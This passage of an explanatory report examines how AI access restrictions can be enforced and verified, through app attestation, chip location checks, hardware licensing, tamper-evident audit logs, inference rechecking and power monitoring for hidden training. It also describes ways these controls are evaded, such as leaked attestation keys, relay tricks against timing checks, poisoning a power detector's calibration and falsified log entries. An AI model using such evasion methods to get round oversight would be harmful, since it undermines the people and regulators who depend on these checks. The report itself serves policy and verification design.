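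A provider's server can't easily tell whether a request comes from the provider's own app or from a script that imitates it. Apple's App Attest, released in 2020, helps the server tell them apart. The phone's security hardware creates a pair of keys, and Apple certifies that the public key belongs to a genuine Apple device running that app. The app then signs its requests with the private key and includes a counter, so nobody can replay an old request. App Attest is a form of remote attestation, but it doesn't measure the whole operating system, and Apple warns that it can't definitively identify a compromised one.

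Google's Play Integrity does a similar job on Android and returns graded results. It reports whether the app is the version Google Play distributes and whether the phone is a certified Android device. Its strictest level also requires proof from the hardware and, on newer versions of Android, a recent security update. A provider could offer its full service to phones that pass the strictest check and a limited one to the rest.

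Apple also lets developers store two bits of information about each device, which remain even if the user deletes the app. An AI provider could use one bit to mark phones it has banned without learning their serial numbers. A reseller who replaces banned accounts would then need new phones as well as new email addresses. The provider would need an appeal process, though, because someone might buy a marked phone second-hand.

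Some Android owners who altered their operating system have passed the strict check with attestation keys leaked from other phones. Google revokes these keys when it finds them. A reseller can also get around the checks by buying genuine phones and automating the taps on their screens. The strict check rejects phones running GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, because Google hasn't certified it.

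Most AI services also have a website, so banned users can use it instead of the app. Google proposed a comparable check for web browsers in 2023 but dropped it that year after critics said it would let websites shut out unusual browsers and devices.

### Settings and networks that an employer controls

An employer owns its work laptops, so it has more power over them than an AI provider does. Its administrator can lock settings and allow only approved programs to run, which would stop staff from installing Ollama and downloading an open-weight model. For Claude Code, the administrator can install a settings file that employees can't override, requiring them to log in through the company's organisation.

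A company can use network rules to let staff use its Claude account but not their personal ones. Blocking Claude's web address would block both, so the company instead sends all traffic through a proxy, a computer that decrypts each request using a certificate installed on the staff's laptops. The proxy adds a line naming the permitted organisation, encrypts the request again and sends it on. Anthropic refuses the request if it comes from an account outside that organisation. OpenAI offers the same kind of control.

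This rule is narrow because it affects only people on the company's network. But the proxy can read everything the staff send, and employees can still get around it by using mobile data on a personal phone.

| Control | Who enforces it | Against whom | Does it survive a hostile owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and app attestation | The AI provider, relying on Apple or Google | Altered apps, scripts and banned phones | Partly, until someone shares a bypass |
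| Locked settings | The employer | Its staff | No, because the owner sets them |
| Network rules | The employer and the AI provider | Staff on the company's network | No, because the owner can remove the added line |

Locked settings and network rules therefore suit a company that wants to comply, but they are useless against a banned company, because the administrator who manages them would be the adversary.

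Mobile networks handle stolen phones more robustly, because the thief controls the phone but not the network. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy research group IAPS, describes how a network checks each phone's identification number against a blocklist and refuses those reported stolen. By the same reasoning, checks in which the provider's server refuses a request are preferable to checks that rely on the device to refuse it.

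### What happened to copy protection

Film companies have tried for three decades to let people play videos on their own equipment without being able to copy them. The protection on DVDs dates from 1996. Programmers later obtained a key from playback software where it had not been hidden. A program that removed the protection followed in October 1999, and nobody could update the players people already owned.

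The companies designed the next system, AACS, so that they could revoke compromised keys. AACS came out with high-definition discs in 2006, and hackers were publishing its keys by early 2007. The companies revoked the affected software's keys that April. In May, hackers published a key for the new discs about a week before the discs went on sale.

HDCP, which protects video sent over the cable between a player and a screen, lasted longer. It came out in 2000, and its master key appeared online in September 2010. Anyone with the master key could create keys for new devices, so revoking individual devices no longer helped.

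Streaming services have done better by expecting some of their protection to fail. Google's Widevine has a software version and a stronger one that uses a TEE, and services often send only low-resolution video to devices with the software version. When the researcher David Buchanan announced in January 2019 that he had broken the software version, this didn't directly expose the higher-resolution video. But old devices remain a weakness. In *WideLeak* (2022), Patat, Sabt and Fouque recovered Widevine keys from a discontinued phone and used them to decrypt video from several services that still supported the phone.

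Better hardware hasn't ended the problem. Ansari lists repeated attacks on SGX, Intel's older TEE, and cites recent tests that found flaws in software built on TrustZone, the TEE technology in many phones. SGX also caused trouble for honest customers, because PCs needed it to play the highest-quality Blu-ray discs and Intel left it out of new consumer processors from 2021. People who had bought the discs couldn't play them on a newer computer.

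AI models inside mobile apps have fared worse than films. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined nearly 47,000 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores. Of the apps with AI models, 41% didn't protect them at all. The researchers extracted the models from 66% of the apps that did use protection, often by running the app and reading the decrypted model from memory. The models were small and many developers probably hadn't tried hard to protect them, so the figures reflect common practice rather than the best possible protection.

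Device controls protect a continuing service better than they protect a secret stored on the device. A single break is enough to release a film or a set of model weights to everyone. But an attacker who fools a phone's check to reach a hosted model has to keep fooling it, and the provider can change the check.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Smuggled chips raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS has too few resources to follow complicated supply chains through many countries. A location check would let BIS focus on suspicious cases.

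GPS is a poor way to do this, because it often works badly inside data centres and an attacker can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. IAPS recommends timing signals instead. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

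*d ≤ 200 × t / 2*,

where *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds. A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs some of the time to compute its signature.

A chip that answers a Tokyo landmark within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of Tokyo, so it can't be in China. It might still be in South Korea, since Busan is also within that distance. The method is much less useful in Hanoi, which is about 140 km from the Chinese border. A reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and a chip in Hanoi might need longer than that just to sign it.

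The owner of a chip can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply might only mean that the network was busy. Honest owners can try again, because only the fastest reply counts. If one attempt in five is fast enough, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. A chip 3,000 km away would fail every time. The method therefore raises far fewer false alarms than a classifier that has to infer a request's purpose.

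An attacker could cheat a location check in several ways. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so someone with a chain of microwave relays could answer from 1,500 km away in 10 milliseconds, a range that reaches part of China from Tokyo. Most smugglers couldn't build such a relay across the sea, but a government perhaps could. Many location methods estimate distance from typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit, and IAPS warns that an attacker could fool these with a private fibre-optic line that avoids the usual congestion. An attacker who extracted the chip's key could leave a small device in Tokyo to answer for it and ship the real chip elsewhere.

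IAPS estimates that delay-based methods locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km and that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is little compared with the price of the chips. These methods don't work on a chip packed in a crate, because it can't respond to the check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore proposes using delay checks for chips in service, and sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour when something looks wrong.

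### Chips that need a licence to run

A location check only reports a problem, while offline licensing would make the chip enforce the rule itself. The chip would need a periodically renewed licence to run at full speed. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation scheme in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance.

In one design, the chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs it together with an allowance of calculations. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, then counts down the allowance as it works. It needs no clock because it counts calculations, and no permanent internet connection because someone can bring the signed reply on a disk. If a chip does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, an allowance for 30 days of continuous work would be about 2.6 × 10²¹ calculations. A chip that was busy half the time would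 take 60 days to use it up. As with leases on keys, a larger allowance protects honest owners from outages but gives smugglers more time to use the chips.

Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher James Petrie to build thousands of small licence-checking blocks into each chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. An attacker would have to disable blocks all over the chip, but one small tamper-proof barrier couldn't enclose them all.

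Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features by licence, but a licensing system that could resist a hostile government would be new. Ansari judges that hardware off-switches still need research and development, and that the power to withhold licences is politically speculative. A stolen signing key would let smugglers license their own chips, much as HDCP's master key let people create device keys.

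### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A licence check decides only whether a chip may run. In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose hardware that could also check whether the chip's work follows agreed rules. A "guarantee processor" monitors the work and can sign a statement that it followed a rule, such as a limit on the total computing used for training. A secure enclosure protects the chip and this processor from tampering. The owner wouldn't have to reveal the model or its data, and the rules could change only with the approval of parties named in advance.

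The most secure arrangement gives the guarantee processor control of the path data takes into and out of the chip. The processor can then detect which chips are working together. This matters because a single chip may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication whatever the project's purpose. The component that connects the chip to the data centre's network is a promising place for the guarantee processor, because operators can sometimes replace that component without the chip maker's help.

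Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add such controls:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into new chips or circuit boards | Strongest security and best access to data | Years of delay |
| Add it to existing machines | Less dependence on the chip maker | Easier to separate from the chip |
| Change the firmware, the chip's built-in software | No new hardware | Needs the manufacturer's signature and is open to physical attack |
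| Use ordinary software in a TEE | Quickest to introduce | Can report what ran but can't stop the owner from running something else |

For built-in hardware, Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Had work started when the report came out in April 2025, the guarantees would have come to cover most frontier development sometime between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which explains their interest in the quicker methods. At the time of the report, an early prototype could measure a chip's power use from outside.

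Tampering is the hardest technical problem. An attacker can replace a chip's firmware and disturb the chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature, which may make an unprotected chip accept the replacement. A tamper-evident enclosure would reveal the damage at the next inspection, which is enough for verifying past use. But an owner willing to get caught could still break the seal and keep using the chip. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to destroy the chip when it detects an intrusion, perhaps with a surge of voltage. It would also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat and never mistake routine maintenance for an attack.

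Petrie and Aarne think government attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate the effort per device. That effort matters because cheating with 10,000 chips would be impractical if each took a month in a specialist laboratory, while a flaw that software could exploit would unlock them all. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats resistance to state attackers as an open problem, along with protecting owners' data and supporting the different ways developers connect their chips.

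### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

Congress has concentrated on checking where chips are, which is much closer to working. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the Chip Security Act, introduced in the House on 15 May 2025, would have required chip makers to include location-checking technology before export.

Lawmakers then gave companies more choice. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) ("Chip Security Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee") reports that this version didn't require companies to install tracking technology or a remote shutdown, and that it counted some existing business practices as security measures. By November, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede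 rastrear sus chips* (2026), companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or location signals. Infobae adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, had found location signals the cheapest of the three.

According to Eastland, the version that congressional leaders cleared for the annual defence bill directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The bill had not yet passed as of early December.

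The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Rep. Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't confirm his account.

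NVIDIA's own product supports Foster's basic point. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA now sells this as part of Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install an open-source program that reads data from the chips and sends it to NVIDIA. It works with three generations of chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the two newest, so there is weaker evidence about the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

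The software was optional at first, which made it nearly useless against smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA then required it for cloud companies in the region that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA extended the requirement to all non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply.

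NVIDIA's announcement greatly weakens the argument that location checks are infeasible. It doesn't prove that the checks will catch a well-prepared smuggler, because installing software on 100,000 chips whose owners cooperate doesn't test that. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, fairly objects that trade associations want proof at global scale before anyone may deploy the technology at that scale.

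### Objections to a remote off-switch

China also objected in the summer of 2025, when its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had location tracking and could "remotely shut down the technology". NVIDIA denied building in a backdoor, and its security chief, David Reber, titled a post "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*.

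Reber argued that any secret backdoor is a dangerous vulnerability. The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out a publicly disclosed location check. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that NVIDIA's software can't disable a chip or change how it behaves. The Chip Security Act wouldn't let anyone disable a diverted chip either. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says its 2025 draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

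An openly documented licensing system would be harder to defend, because an American authority could still stop renewing licences for a hospital in a country that had quarrelled with Washington. China's fear about where the policy is going is therefore reasonable, even if its complaint about the H20 was wrong. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. Foreign buyers who expect such a law may choose Chinese chips, on which the United States would have neither a location check nor an off-switch.

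### How device and chip controls compare

| Test | User's device | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Can single out a phone, an app or a company's accounts | Can single out a machine or a rough location |
| Verifiable by an outsider | Depends on evidence from Apple, Google or the employer | An outsider can time replies itself, if it trusts the chip's key |
| Proportional | Can limit one app, feature or account | Can slow or stop a whole machine if it has licensing |

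The chip is a better place than the user's device to enforce rules about where hardware may go, but it works badly for rules about who may use it, because a Chinese-owned company can rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every location check.

A chip can reveal even less about purpose, because it multiplies the same kinds of matrices for a vaccine researcher as for someone designing a virus. If 5,000 people share a server and one of them is planning an attack, switching off its chips also blocks the other 4,999, whereas the provider's request filter might stop only the attacker.

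## Audit logs: showing afterwards what was and was not done

If a provider says it blocked one attacker and left the other 4,999 users alone, an outsider needs records to check the claim.

### What the log has to contain

| Field | Example | Does it need the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Account number, or a pseudonym | No |
| Model and filter version | Fable 5 with the filter of 1 July | No |
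| Rule and its version | "Listed organisations only", version 3 | No |
| Evidence for the decision | "Issuer confirmed residence", or a filter's score | No |
| Decision | Allowed, refused, sent to a weaker model, suspended | No |
| Time | 14:02:07 on 3 July | No |
| Fingerprint of the exchange | Hash of the text and a random number | Only to compute it |
| The exchange itself | Request and answer | Yes |

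An official who wants to know whether any unlisted organisation used Mythos 5 in July can find out from the logged credential, model, decision and time. But if a hospital complains that a filter wrongly blocked a question about toxins, someone has to read the question to check.

The log has to include the filter version because Anthropic replaced Fable 5's filter during the June shutdown, and the same request might be treated differently before and after. The provider also has to log the requests it allows, because an auditor can estimate over-blocking from the blocked requests but can find the targets who got through only by looking at the allowed ones.

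A billion log entries of 300 bytes each, without conversation text, take up 300 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Adding 10 kilobytes of conversation text to each entry would bring the total to about 10 terabytes. That is still cheap to store, so the main objection to keeping conversations is privacy.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The provider hashes each entry *eᵢ* together with the previous result:

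*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)*

Suppose an auditor saves the latest hash every evening. If the provider later changes entry 500, every hash from there on changes too, and the chain no longer matches the auditor's copy. But checking one old entry against the latest hash requires processing every entry after it. In a log of a billion entries, that could include hundreds of millions of records about other customers.

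A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. With eight entries, it works like this:

1. The provider hashes each entry, which gives *L₁* to *L₈*.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that *N₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)*, and likewise for *N₃₄*, *N₅₆* and *N₇₈*.
3. It does the same again to get *N₁₄ = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)* and *N₅₈ = H(N₅₆ ‖ N₇₈)*.
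4. It hashes those two together to get a single hash, the root *R = H(N₁₄ ‖ N₅₈)*.
5. It signs the root, the number of entries and the time, and publishes the result.

A customer who holds entry 3 can use an inclusion proof to check that the entry is in the log. The proof consists of three hashes, *L₄*, *N₁₂* and *N₅₈*, so the customer doesn't see anyone else's records. The customer hashes the entry to get *L₃*, combines it with *L₄* to get *N₃₄*, combines that with *N₁₂* to get *N₁₄*, and combines that with *N₅₈*. If the result matches the published root, the entry is in the log.

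Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A proof of thirty 32-byte hashes is 960 bytes long and is enough for a tree of 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion. A log a thousand times larger would need ten more hashes.

A consistency proof shows that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added at the end. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. The two roots are

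*R₆ = H(N₁₄ ‖ N₅₆)* and *R₈ = H(N₁₄ ‖ H(N₅₆ ‖ N₇₈))*.

The provider sends *N₁₄*, *N₅₆* and *N₇₈*, and the auditor computes both roots from them. If the provider had altered any of the first six entries, it couldn't supply hashes that produce both published roots. For a log of a billion entries, this proof needs at most 31 hashes.

A provider could still keep two logs and show one to its regulator and the other to its customers. The two groups would discover this by comparing signed roots, and two conflicting signed roots would prove that the provider had cheated. Bicakci recommends a log like those of Certificate Transparency, the public system that records the certificates websites use to identify themselves. A provider could also post its roots on a public blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. As Allen and colleagues note, blockchains don't keep data confidential by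 themselves, so the provider should post only the roots.

Nobody can remove an entry from such a log without changing the root. A provider can still keep a promise to delete conversations by storing them elsewhere and logging only their fingerprints. Once it deletes a conversation and its random number, nobody can use the fingerprint to confirm a guess about what the conversation contained.

### Whether the entries are true

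A provider can write a false entry and then preserve it unaltered. One remedy is to run the filter inside a TEE and have the TEE sign each entry, much as Attestable Audits and Proof-of-Guardrail do with test results and answers. The provider then can't record "refused" for a request that the filter allowed. Bicakci adds a timestamp from an outside authority and has the operator publish hashes of its approved model, rules and software beforehand. The rules stay secret, but the operator can't change them retroactively to justify a decision. He would prefer an independent body to maintain the list of hashes, because the operator has a conflict of interest. The TEE's signature still doesn't guarantee that the facts in the account record are true.

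An auditor can also rerun a sample of logged requests to check whether the model named in the log produced the logged answers. This is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same request. Models choose each word partly at random, but the auditor can reproduce those choices by using the same starting number, called a seed. Even then, small differences remain, which *LLM-42* (2026) traces to how computers round numbers. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁷) − 10¹⁷ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) gives 1. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting tiny difference can occasionally change a word and everything after it.

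Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to make the computation exactly repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) needs this because it settles disputes by comparing independent reruns, so a one-bit difference would make an honest provider look dishonest. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed, checks it with a repeatable method, and goes back to correct any mismatch.

The other way is to tolerate small differences and look for large ones. *DiFR* (2025) compares each logged token, or word fragment, with the one that a trusted copy of the model would choose given the same random seed. It needed no more than 300 tokens to detect a provider that had compressed its model's weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. Its AUC was above 0.999, which means that given one honest and one altered output picked at random, the test would rate the altered one as more suspicious over 99.9% of the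 time.

Rechecking takes fairly little computing, because the auditor already has the answer and the model can process all of it at once instead of generating it word by word. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that this processing typically has 3 to 10 times the throughput of generation. Rechecking 1% of answers would therefore take very roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of the original computing.

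Random checks work well against widespread cheating but can miss rare cases. Suppose a provider secretly removed the filter for one customer, whose 1,000 requests are among a billion in the log. A million random checks would have only a 63% chance of including any of that customer's requests. If the provider had falsified only the customer's name, recomputation wouldn't reveal it, because the model gives the same answer whoever asks.

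### Whether anything ran outside the log

A provider could also leave requests out of the log. If it gave every user a signed receipt, users could check that their own requests had been logged. This would expose omissions that hurt users, such as a missing record of a wrongful refusal, but not a secret deal with a banned company, since that company would have no reason to complain.

The most thorough treatment of unlogged use is Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation that hasn't been through formal peer review. It concerns agreements between countries that don't trust each other. An inspector has to check that what a country declares is accurate and follows the rules, that its known data centres do nothing else, and that it has no secret ones. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of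 evidence:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Current chips are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | Key technology still needs development |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use with declared work | The analysis has unsolved problems |
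| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments spy on each other | Third parties can't easily verify the findings |

A cheat will look for the violation that is easiest to hide, so the chance of catching one is roughly the chance of detecting that violation. The chip layer offers the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but replacing insecure chips would be expensive. In Baker and colleagues' example, replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The network taps and sensors could be added to existing machines, and the last three layers need little new technology.

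The sensor layer is a kind of bookkeeping for chip time. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours to account for each day. If the log covers 20,000 and the chips were idle for another 1,000, the operator has to explain the remaining 3,000.

Two recent studies tested whether power measurements can reveal hidden training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and trained a detector only on the work the operator had declared, answering requests and sitting idle. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

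These are excellent results, but the model had only 168 million weights, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusted the disguise to evade the detector. He also found that an operator could sabotage the detector by secretly training while the inspector recorded the declared work. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold cut detection of one kind of disguised training to zero. The detector still detected undisguised training, so testing it on a known training run wouldn't have exposed the sabotage.

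Kimpson also summarises two earlier studies of detectors that learned from examples of training. Both were about 97% to 98% accurate in ordinary conditions. Detection fell as low as 43% in one study and 48% in the other when the detectors faced some disguises they hadn't seen before. In the study with the 48% result, a second test restored detection to at least 98%.

A meter for a whole building is easier to install than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a way to identify training from the rhythm of a data centre's power use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations,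 but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% to 267% more computing. All the power readings were simulated, so the method still needs to be tested in a real data centre.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the data centre's internal network, where an outsider can't see it. Inspectors would therefore need access to the site or help from the electricity company.

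For access restrictions, the bigger problem is that these tests are designed to detect training. A banned customer's unlogged request causes the same kind of work as everyone else's logged requests, so its power pattern doesn't distinguish it. Total power use would reveal unlogged requests only if there were a very large number of them. If the bookkeeping in the 1,000-chip data centre were accurate to 2%, about 480 chip-hours could go missing unnoticed. With eight chips to a server and 2,000 tokens a second from each server, that is enough for about 860,000 answers of 500 tokens. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to the use of thousands of chips over several months, and it would not help find one person with a secret account.

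### Fable 5's retention rule

Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the conversations. If the automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and the system records each access in what Anthropic calls a "tamper-proof log". Outsiders could check that claim if Anthropic published the log's roots.

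The rule overrode some business customers' zero data retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing after it answers. Anthropic acknowledged in June that this had a downside, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, also declined because it didn't want to expose its secret test questions. Anthropic can also keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Court orders are another risk. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased.

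In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed an alternative. Automated software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay on the customer's systems or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* soon announced a similar system, in which the customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account and the software sends its warnings to the customer's staff.

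Anthropic's arrangement should work well if a thief has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It is much weaker against a reseller running a distillation campaign, since the reseller would receive the warnings about itself. OpenAI gets a warning in both cases, but its staff can't check whether the warning is correct unless the customer agrees to share the conversation. In both systems, the AI company's own software still has to read the text. DeepLearning.AI points out that neither company has explained in detail how this works or published an independent audit.

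Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pressure from business customers. The headline overstates the change because, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day minimum retention period is still the default, even for Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. Eligible customers can have zero retention temporarily while Anthropic introduces the new system.

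A stricter design would encrypt each conversation with its own key and divide that key among the provider, the customer and an independent reviewer, so that any two of them could open it. The provider couldn't read the conversation alone, but it could investigate with the reviewer's help if the customer refused. The customer and the reviewer could also open it for an appeal that the provider opposed. The log would record every opening, and after 30 days any two of them could make the conversation permanently unreadable by deleting their shares. Encryption and automated scanning for patterns across accounts would both have to happen inside a TEE, because otherwise the provider could copy the unencrypted text.

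### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Under Article 12, these systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Regulators can demand access to the logs under Article 21.

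These duties don't apply yet. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that took effect in July moved it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The Act prescribes specific log entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These entries include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any other protection against tampering. A bank that used Fable 5 to assess loans would have to keep its own logs, because Anthropic's 30-day record wouldn't meet the six-month minimum. The Act wouldn't normally require a log of a decision to close a chatbot account, because that isn't one of the high-risk uses.

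US export rules generally require companies to keep export records for five years (15 C.F.R. § 762.6). If giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export, providers may have to keep records of that access for much longer than 30 days. It isn't clear whether those records would have to include the conversations.

### Using the log to appeal

With a suitable log, an appeal against a suspension such as Belo's could work like this:

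1. The provider sends the user the log entry for the suspension, an inclusion proof, and the random numbers behind the fingerprints of the flagged conversations.
2. The user checks the proof against the published root and reads which rule the provider applied, in which version, and on what evidence.
3. If a fact is wrong, such as the user's country of residence, the user sends proof of the correct one.
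4. If the dispute is about a conversation, the user gives the reviewer a saved copy and its random number. The reviewer hashes them and checks that the result matches the fingerprint in the log.
5. The reviewer runs the logged version of the filter on the conversation and then judges whether the rule should have applied.
6. If the user wins, the provider restores the account and adds the correction as a new entry. The original entry stays, so the mistake remains visible.

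The user chooses which conversations to reveal, and the provider doesn't have to keep any of them for the appeal. But once the provider has deleted its copy, a user who hasn't saved one can't use step 4. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals among the challenges for private systems of this kind.

A detailed explanation could also help a real attacker avoid the filter next time. The provider could give the user the name of the rule and show the exact evidence only to an independent reviewer. That is a reasonable compromise if the reviewer can overrule the provider.

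Most people whose accounts a provider wrongly closes will never appeal, so someone should also read the log on their behalf. About 11 million of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 drew no appeal. An auditor with access to the log and the underlying evidence could review a random sample of 1,000 of those bans. If 20 were wrong, the auditor could estimate that Anthropic had wrongly closed about 220,000 accounts, with a margin of error of roughly 95,000.

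## Combining the layers into one graded restriction

The June order applied to users based on their location, passport and employer, but the danger behind it depended on what they asked the model to do. No single layer can establish all of these facts, so an enforcer who wants a narrow rule has to split it into clauses and assign each clause to a layer that can check it.

### A narrower version of the June order

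Suppose Commerce Secretary Lutnick had wanted to keep the jailbreak away from hackers and both models away from hostile intelligence services, while disturbing everyone else as little as possible. He could have sent Anthropic an order like this:

1. Mythos 5 stays available to the 111 organisations that officials approved for the earlier Mythos model, including their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's own employees.
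2. Fable 5 stays available to the public, but Anthropic sends every programming request to a weaker model.
3. Anthropic builds a filter against the reported jailbreak, and clause 2 ends when government testers confirm that the filter works.
4. Anthropic refuses connections from countries under a US arms embargo.
5. Anthropic refuses accounts controlled by companies or agencies from those countries, wherever the account holder is.
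6. Members of the public may use Fable 5 for advanced security work only if they prove that they are US citizens or permanent residents.
7. Anthropic proves to officials that every server answering customers runs the new filter.
8. Nobody may pass the models' answers to a foreign military-intelligence service.
9. The order expires after 21 days unless the Secretary renews it and publishes his reasons.

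| Clause | Layer | Earliest enforcement in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved organisations | Account | Same day |
| 2. Programming requests | Request | Same day, roughly |
| 3. New filter | Request | About 18 days |
| 4. Embargoed countries | Network address | Same day, except against VPNs |
| 5. Controlled companies | Account | Same day for known cases, weeks for others |
| 6. Citizenship | Account | Weeks |
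| 7. Proof of the filter | Running machine and log | Same day for samples, probably months for every server |
| 8. Passing on answers | None | Never |
| 9. Expiry | None needed | Same day |

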